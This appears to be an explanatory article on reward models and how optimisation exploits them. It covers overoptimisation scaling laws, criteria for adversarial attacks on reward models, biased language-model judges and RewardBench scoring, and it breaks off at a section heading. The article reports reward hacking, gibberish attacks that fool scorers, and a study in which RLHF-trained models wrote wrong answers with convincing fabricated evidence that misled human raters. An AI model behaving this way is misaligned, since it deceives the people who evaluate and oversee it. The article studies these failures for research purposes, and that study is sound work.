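# Adversarial Stress-Testing and Robustness Benchmarks for Reward Models

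## Reward models and how optimisation exploits them

A reward model is a neural network, usually adapted from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use one because training a language model requires judgements on far more responses than people could read. They collect a limited set of human judgements, train the reward model to predict them, and then use its scores to train a second language model, the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the scores only estimate human judgement, a policy that learns to score high enough can end up writing responses that people like less than the ones it wrote earlier in training.

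### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data usually consists of preference pairs. Each pair holds one prompt and two responses, and a label records which response the annotator chose and which they rejected. To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

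P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable, which means minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the model ranks a pair correctly with a score gap of 1, and 1.31 when it ranks the pair incorrectly by the same gap. A model that always gives both responses the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on every pair.

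This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a raw score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same model. The loss also constrains the network only through the responses in the training pairs. The network's scores for quite different kinds of response are a by-product of training that nobody has checked.

The formula treats human choices as noisy, and the noise can be considerable. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of a human annotator and sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% contradicted the model's own ranking, because it scored the two responses similarly in so many of the pairs.

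### Scalar and generative reward models

The reward model described so far is scalar, meaning a language model with its word-predicting output replaced by a layer that produces a single number. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list several drawbacks of this design, including that it gives no reasons for its score. Fine-tuning for a task so unlike next-word prediction can also distort what the underlying model had learned, which makes it perform worse on unfamiliar data.

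A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. NVIDIA's model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads the conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, and infers that they carry a lower risk of reward hacking, where a policy gains reward without improving the quality that the reward was meant to measure.

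Much of today's training needs no reward model, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Learned reward models and language-model judges are used for tasks without such a check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions by agents among these tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) divides the work in the same way, using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and a generative reward model, instead of the older scalar kind, for the rest. In the experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and training with an automatic verifier plateaued whatever prompts the researchers used, which suggests that this division will last for a while.

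### Two ways to optimise against the score

The simpler way leaves the policy untouched. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest. No weights change, but the responses that come out follow a different distribution from the ones that went in, and researchers measure the size of the shift by its KL divergence. To compute it, take a response from the new distribution, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and average over responses. Identical distributions give zero. For best-of-n the usual formula is

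KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000 (the unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm). Once n is large, every doubling adds about 0.7.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at best return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is tight when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, so it is a fair approximation for long free-form answers but a poor one for yes-or-no questions.

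The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The usual algorithms for this are proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which differ mainly in the baseline they compare each response's reward with. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution to the objective. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward / λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If λ = 0.1 and two responses were equally likely at the start, one that scores a single point higher ends up about 22,000 times as likely as the other, whether the extra point reflects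 a better answer or a scoring error.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose that one response in a thousand is badly overrated, meaning that the reward model scores it highly but competent human judges reject it. A tester who reads a hundred random responses will miss the problem about nine times in ten. Best-of-1,000 sampling will draw at least one such response on about 63% of prompts, and will return it if it outscores the good answers. An error too rare to show up in an ordinary test can therefore dominate the output of a system that optimises against the score. This is why researchers call the policy an adversary. The term does not imply intention, only that selection or training favours whatever scores highly, including overrated responses.

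Reinforcement learning goes further than selection, because it produces responses that the starting policy would almost never have written. Pan and colleagues describe the policy moving further from the reward model's data during training, so that the reward model has to extrapolate. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also identify this shift as the core problem, because the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed. Policies often pick up banal patterns, such as the length, markdown formatting, particular short word sequences and emojis that Huang and colleagues mention.

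*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies became larger and more capable, they increasingly tended to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the policy. Generative reward models that reason before judging helped, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA's engineers responded by building a larger generative reward model on top of the Ultra model itself, using more training data.

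### Proxy and gold reward: the experiment of 2022

Measuring the damage requires both the true reward and the reward model's estimate at many stages of optimisation, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing human labellers with a large reward model and defining its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They then trained a smaller model to imitate it, whose score is the proxy reward.

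The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. A policy of 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised against each proxy alone, by best-of-n and separately by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

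The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it for a time, peaked and then fell. The stage at which the two part company, with proxy reward still going up and gold reward going down, is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold reward for each method, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

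Here α sets the early gain and β the drag that eventually outweighs it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero, no better than the starting policy, at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that the second formula cannot be right very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.

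Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β and higher peaks. More training data also helped, but only past a threshold. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones clearly helped.

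One riddle from the experiment shows errors that the averages hide. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy is a small model with 12 million parameters. At n = 10, the winning answer is a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the winner is a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner describes a pothole and has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model therefore also makes mistakes, and nobody corrects them in this design.

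Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting responses by proxy reward then partly favours those whose noise happens to be high. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, only half of each gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Under their assumptions about the noise, gold reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They expect that the fall comes from responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may have learned that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will keep lengthening answers after this stops being true. This explanation fits the curves and the way β shrinks as proxies grow, but the researchers did not isolate it experimentally.

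Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward, so KL divergence is a misleading scale for comparing how much the two methods optimise. The KL penalty raised the proxy reward attainable at a given divergence but not the gold reward, and its effect on gold reward resembled that of stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This seems at odds with what NVIDIA's engineers saw in 2026, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes, and the 2022 paper cautions that its curves may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively.

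Every model in the study belonged to the GPT-3 generation, so its coefficients should not be applied to current systems. The overall pattern has lasted better. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation persists across RLHF, selection at inference time, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

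Aouad and colleagues reused the synthetic design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, to study a question Gao and colleagues had left open, which was how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold reward attainable by best-of-n grew roughly as √(log M). Across this range, 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted the results far worse. Growth proportional to log M fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the two logarithmic fits could not be separated. Their theory also gives a rule of thumb that the allowed KL divergence should grow with log M. They have yet to test it with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

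Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 sampling, but their proxies shared an architecture and learned from the same annotator. Reward models from different developers may match on a public test set of preference pairs such as RewardBench and still differ in everything that the 2022 experiment held constant.

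## Deciding what counts as a failure and who judges it

Before searching for responses that a reward model overrates, a tester has to choose a criterion for success and a source of gold judgements. Papers differ on both, so an attack success rate of 100% in one paper and 20% in another does not necessarily mean that the first paper's reward model is weaker.

### Criteria for a successful attack

The loosest criterion asks for a pair of responses that the target reward model and the gold judgement rank in opposite orders. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write it as

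target(A) > target(B) while gold(A) < gold(B).

This is the same error that benchmark accuracy measures. A reward model with 75% accuracy makes it on a quarter of the test pairs, with no attacker involved. The criterion ignores how much worse A is than B, and Bukharin and colleagues noticed that pairs of similar responses sometimes met the criterion by chance.

They therefore added a stricter test for cases where the gold judgement is a score. It uses z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a response's score is from the average for ordinary responses from the starting policy. The attack succeeds if the response's z-score is above 0 on the target and below −1.96 on gold. (The paper describes the gold cutoff as the bottom 5% of ordinary responses, but on a normal curve −1.96 cuts off the lowest 2.5%.) TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on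 18.8% of test prompts under the loose criterion and on none under the strict one.

The strict test misses responses that are clearly poor but not among the very worst. It also sets a low bar for the target score. A response that the target scores as exactly average would win best-of-16 sampling only if the other 15 responses all scored below average, which happens about once in 33,000 tries if scores are spread evenly around the average. Passing the strict test therefore shows that the target fails to penalise a terrible response, but optimisation might never favour that response.

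Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid collecting new gold judgements by reusing the labels of existing preference pairs. They edit the rejected response until it outscores the chosen one, and assume that the edits have not improved it. That assumption is safe for scrambled characters but less so for fluent word replacements. The criterion is easy to meet when the two responses start with nearly equal scores, and it misses cases where a bad response's score rises sharply but stays just below that of an excellent chosen response. When they insert unrelated sentences into a chosen response, they instead count any rise in score as a successful attack.

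The threshold for a successful attack can also be the score of a strong reference answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if its response scores above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Nobody checks the quality of the response, so the rule works only because the attack produces text that any reader would recognise as nonsense. If the responses were fluent, the rule would count it as a failure when the reward model correctly scored a better answer above GPT-5's. It would also miss bad responses that outscore the policy's usual answers but not GPT-5's, which could still mislead training.

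Fixed cut-offs are simpler when scores have a stable meaning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies coding tasks scored from 0 to 1 by two sets of tests, and calls a solution a hack when its proxy reward reaches one threshold and its gold reward is at or below another. A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so a tester has to set cut-offs relative to other responses.

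Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets and how the tester counts them. Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt and count each separately. In one of their attacks, 92.9% of responses succeeded, while 94% of prompts had at least one success. Bukharin and colleagues generate four attacks per prompt and keep the most promising. Tamber and colleagues allow up to 512 rounds of editing with 256 candidates in each, or about 131,000 scored texts for a single response. They warn that smaller budgets can make a model look more robust than it is.

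### One prompt under the loose and strict criteria

Suppose the starting policy writes many ordinary responses to one prompt. Their target scores average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their gold scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The loose criterion uses one of these responses, C, as its comparison. C has a target score of 2.2 and a gold score of 0.6.

| Response | Target score (z) | Gold score (z) | Loose, against C | Strict |
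|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 (+0.4) | 0.3 (−0.25) | success | no success |
| B | 4.1 (+1.4) | −1.9 (−3.0) | success | success |

A is an ordinary answer, slightly worse than C, that the target ranks slightly higher. B is far worse than almost anything the policy normally writes, but the target ranks it above most of the policy's normal output.

A response that scored 5.0 on the target and −0.9 on gold would be harder to classify. It would beat B in best-of-n sampling even though about 96% of ordinary responses would be better, but it would not pass the strict test, which here requires a gold score below −1.07.

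The two criteria also differ in how often they would be met by chance. If the target's scores were unrelated to quality, about half of all random pairs would meet the loose criterion, but only about 1.25% of ordinary responses would meet the strict one (half of the lowest 2.5%).

### Ranking errors, biases and failures found by search

Response A is an ordinary ranking error. Two answers are close in quality, the target puts them in the wrong order, and nothing suggests it would do the same with the next pair. Such errors can slow training without reversing it, and some do no harm, so the number of disagreements is a poor measure of damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on reinforcement learning, and proves that some make true reward rise faster. For example, a low proxy reward for mediocre responses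 can steer the policy away from them.

A systematic bias shifts scores in the same direction across many prompts because of a feature such as length. A tester can find one by comparing average scores, without any search. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on preference data with a growing share of the labels flipped. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels flipped. At that point the labels carried no information about quality, and the model scored partly by length.

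Some overrated responses turn up only through search. On one reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average, random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) scored −3.4, and nonsense from their trained attacker scored 43.8. A tester who sampled only random gibberish would have concluded that the model was safe. Finding an overrated response through search proves that it exists, but does not show how soon an ordinary policy would produce something similar.

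### Three stand-ins for the truth

A larger reward model is the most convenient gold judge. It scores every response without generating text, gives the same score each time, and supports the strict criterion. But it is also a reward model, so it can have exploitable flaws of its own. Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as gold in their synthetic experiments. Elsewhere in the same paper, they attacked that model and found that it rewarded gibberish in the middle of long responses. A policy can also overfit a fixed gold model, so *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) adds GPT-4 as a check and treats a policy as hacked if the gold model's evaluation improves while GPT-4's gets worse.

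Language-model judges can cost far less than human ones, but the gap depends on the model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labelling hate speech in TikTok comments cost $0.083 per label with humans and $0.001 with GPT-5.2. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), labels from three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per example, compared with an estimated $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted model.

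These judges tend to err towards approval. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of judge errors in 14 of 20 experimental settings. In a robustness test, a gold judge with this bias misses failures. Bukharin and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which varied considerably between judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that even short, meaningless strings can win approval from some judge models.

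Optimisation makes the problem worse. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the ones it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. After training, judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers. Even when judges from all three families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap between accepted and correct answers fell from 74 percentage points to between 9 and 13.

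Adding judges therefore gives less protection than one would expect from their number. Judges also tend to reject the same correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), most of the other judges rejected 61–88% of the correct answers that a given judge had rejected, but only 16–36% of those it had accepted.

In Zhou's experiment, making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut the share of wrong answers it approved from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method suits questions with a single short answer, but it is hard to see how it would work for an essay.

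Bukharin and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the judge picks the same response both times. In Wu's experiments, models abandoned an earlier preference in a median of 91% of trials when the experimenter explicitly pressured them, which suggests starting a new conversation for each judgement. If the tester can afford one expert, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a way to check whether the model agrees with that expert more closely than non-expert annotators do.

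Human raters are usually the final judges, and the most expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of ambiguous pronouns, discarding unreliable workers raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. Judging whole answers costs more than attaching short labels. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgement of an answer about a text. Specialists such as oncologists can charge up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). Human evaluations are therefore small. Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators judge 50 samples per attack method. With 50 samples, a measured success rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

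People's choices are also less firm than the word "gold" implies. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to compare pairs of responses and then justify their choices. On four trials each, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they missed 91% of these swaps. That result mainly concerns how well people remember their choices. It is more worrying for a tester that the same workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

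### Human raters and trained policies

Wen and colleagues tested whether optimisation can also mislead people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Both tasks had known correct outcomes, so the researchers could check the raters as well as the models. They trained the question-answering model with PPO twice, once against a reward model built for the task and once against a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how their raters checked code.

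Thirty-five people hired through Upwork judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the ability to run their own tests. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

Correctness barely changed, but approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 on programming. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

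| Task and training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers, using the full three minutes per question in both conditions and writing slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. After training, the model's wrong answers contained more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the rise in wrongly accepted answers was much smaller.

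Later work undermined part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before the policy saw them. They estimate that this left 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward models never saw the passage at all, so training could teach the policy to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

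Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, but used a newer base model and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. They also tried the newer model with the passages again shortened for the policy and withheld from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the true reward no longer fell as the proxy rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the earlier fall. They did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, where the code had also cut about 30% of the problem descriptions.

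Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that truncation is common in popular training software and that withholding the passage imitated people with no time to check a long text. The human measurements are still good evidence that a trained policy's mistakes can fool hurried raters more often, but weak evidence that well-run RLHF produces such a policy.

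### What an attacker needs to see

Many attacks need only the reward model's scores. The attacker submits a response, reads its score and adjusts. A policy learns the same way during training, so these attacks come closest to the risk developers face. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker this way, without access to the target's weights, gradients or internal activations. Bukharin and colleagues' method also needs scores from a second reward model, because it looks for responses that the target rates highly and the second model rates poorly. The simplest attacks that Tamber and colleagues use insert, delete or swap characters and words, score each version and keep the best.

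An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients and use them to estimate how the score would change if one token replaced another. HotFlip, one of the attacks Tamber and colleagues used, relies on these estimates to choose which replacements to try.

Without any access to the target, an attacker can only reuse responses that fooled another model. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on a Skywork reward model transferred weakly and that attacks did not transfer between different Nemotron models, while Zhou's wrong answers fooled judges from several families. One possible explanation is that many judges share a weakness to plausible mistakes, while the preference for missing punctuation that Bukharin and colleagues found in one Nemotron model is specific to that model.

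Developers testing their own reward model have its weights and can run all of these attacks. An outsider who can only query scores may still prove that a model is exploitable, but an outsider's failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a developer's.

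## Measuring accuracy with RewardBench and similar test sets

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of examples rather than searching for its mistakes. The builders collect prompts and responses, decide which responses are right, and publish the set. Anyone can then score the responses with a reward model and count how often the right one gets the highest score. Results are easy to compare because every model is tested on the same examples, but the examples cover only the kinds of error that the builders included.

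Before such benchmarks existed, developers usually measured accuracy on preference pairs held out from older training sets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RewardBench* that accuracy on those sets tops out at 60–70% because annotators often disagreed about which response was better. For their benchmark, they wanted pairs in which one response was better for a reason others could check, such as a bug or a factual error in the other response.

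### RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs. The reward model scores the two responses separately and wins the item if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The pairs fall into four categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) takes responses from two existing chat evaluations, often with a wide gap in quality. In one subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Alpaca, an early model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the rejected one.
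- Chat Hard (456 pairs) draws mostly on LLMBar, a dataset built to fool language-model judges. Many of its rejected responses are polished answers to a slightly different question.
- Safety (740 pairs) includes dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words and deserve an answer.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against code with a bug, often only one or two tokens apart, and reference solutions to mathematics problems against faulty ones.

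Lambert and colleagues average accuracy within each category, weighting code and mathematics equally, and then average across categories. Their original formula also included a fifth category of older preference sets at half weight. Later papers often drop this category, so one model can have two RewardBench scores. ArmoRM, the leader in the 2024 paper, scores 89.0 with the older sets and 90.8 without them.

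RewardBench scores rose quickly. Starling-RM-34B, which led the leaderboard at launch according to the Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench* announcement, scored 81.4 in the RewardBench paper. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 92.5 later in 2024, and 93.1 after retraining. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) raised the best score in its comparison from 93.1 to 93.6. With this number of items, that half-point gain is about the same size as the sampling error of either score, so RewardBench can no longer reliably separate strong reward models.

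The averages also hid some odd failures. Starling-RM-34B correctly ranked only 31.3% of the LLMBar pairs in which the rejected response answers a similar but different question. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the model tended to prefer the wrong answer on these pairs. Leaderboard positions still influenced which models people used. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the retrained Skywork model topped RewardBench at release and was the most-downloaded dedicated reward model of the five it studied.

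### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed both the prompts and the format. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people typed to a chatbot, which the WildChat project collected with their consent. The responses come from 20 models, with some written by people. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, so a benchmark with a single source of responses would give some reward models an advantage.

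In five of the six domains, each item has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model gets credit only if the correct response scores highest, so random guessing would score about 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Domain | Items | Responses | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary answers, and answers from models told to add subtle errors | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with spot checks |
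| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers to a prompt with an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that tests the rule, then a check by hand |
| Math | 183 | Solutions sampled from several models | Majority vote on the answer, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | One refusal and three answers that comply | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | One answer to the prompt and three to altered versions of it | The way the responses were produced |
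| Ties | 102 | Several correct answers and many incorrect ones | The researchers, with help from AI models |

For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise the item might compare a poor answer that obeys the rule with an excellent one that breaks it, and people could reasonably disagree about which is better. Malik and colleagues also removed rules so strict that obeying them ruined the answer.

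In the Factuality experiments, items were hardest when every incorrect response contained mistakes that a model had made on its own. Reward models were better at spotting errors that a model had added on request, so a benchmark made only of such errors would probably overstate their accuracy.

In the Safety domain, as Malik and colleagues describe it, the correct response is always the refusal. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore score 100% on it, so testing for excessive refusal still requires something like the 250 harmless prompts in RewardBench.

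The Ties domain works differently because its questions have several right answers. If the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, red and green are both correct, and a reward model should give them similar scores, well above that of any wrong answer. The domain score combines two tests. The first requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one. The second requires the gap between the correct and incorrect answers to exceed the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones.

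Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers red, green and violet scores of 5.0, 4.7 and 4.2, and gives the best wrong answer, brown, 3.1. The model passes both tests because violet scores above brown and the gap between them, 1.1, is larger than the 0.8 spread from red to violet. If violet scored 3.4 instead, the model would still pass the first test but fail the second, with a gap of 0.3 and a spread of 1.6. A policy trained on those scores would gain more from replacing violet with red than from replacing brown with violet, so it would learn to say red every time.

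### Pairwise and four-way scores

One Math item in RewardBench 2 gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct response calls it acute and scalene, and the three incorrect ones call it obtuse. Suppose a reward model gives the correct response 3.1 and the others 3.4, 2.2 and 0.7. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly, which would count as 67% in a pairwise test. RewardBench 2 gives the model no credit for this item, because best-of-4 sampling would return the incorrect response that scored 3.4.

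Over a whole benchmark the difference is large. If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its three comparisons on each item are independent, it wins all three on

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73% of items. The comparisons are not really independent, because all three involve the same correct response. Random scores make this obvious. They rank half of all pairs correctly, which would give 12.5% if the comparisons were independent, but the correct response comes first 25% of the time.

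If errors are not assumed to be independent, a model with 90% pairwise accuracy can have a four-way score anywhere from 70% to 90%. The score is 70% when no item contains more than one error, because the model then fails 30% of items. It rises to 90% if the model loses all three comparisons on every item where it loses any.

The same arithmetic shows the most that the new format can contribute to the drop between the two benchmarks. The original 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 92.5 on RewardBench and 73.1 on RewardBench 2. If its pairwise accuracy had stayed at 92.5%, its four-way score would have been at least 77.5%. The format can therefore explain at most 15 of the 19 points lost, and the rest must come from harder material or from the separate scoring of Ties.

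Splitting RewardBench 2 items into pairs and reporting pairwise accuracy can easily give a figure near 90% for a model that would score in the 70s on the official leaderboard. The two scores cannot be compared, and no formula converts one into the other. The best evidence for this comes from another benchmark, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024), which tested each model both on pairs and on lists in which one winner has to beat at least two losers. On helpfulness, GPT-4o got 81.5% of the pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B were almost level on pairs, at 66.1% and 67.1%, but scored 29.9% and 49.1% on lists.

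Other changes to the procedure are easier to miss. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 items from each of the other domains to develop its method, leaving only 60 items to test precise instruction following. Leaving out Ties alone would widen the leading model's advantage over the next one from 2.0 points in the full results to 4.2.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best models scored about 77% when RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025. Malik and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and by then the highest score was 84.1%. Some results from the revised leaderboard are below. LMUnit, Gemini and Claude are language models acting as judges.

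| Model | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 76.7 |
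| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |

The newest general-purpose models on this leaderboard date from 2025, and the frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the current limit may be higher than 84.1%.

Precise instruction following is the hardest domain by a wide margin. Only six of the 21 models listed scored above 50% on it. The low scores matter less for instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u, because a developer can use the program instead of the reward model. They are more worrying for instructions that no program can check, although the benchmark does not test those directly.

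RewardBench 2 also ranks some models differently from RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on popular public preference datasets. The model trained on Infinity-Preference scored higher on RewardBench than the one trained on a version of UltraFeedback (88.1 vs. 85.0), but lower on RewardBench 2 (61.0 vs. 64.7).

### Labels made by language models

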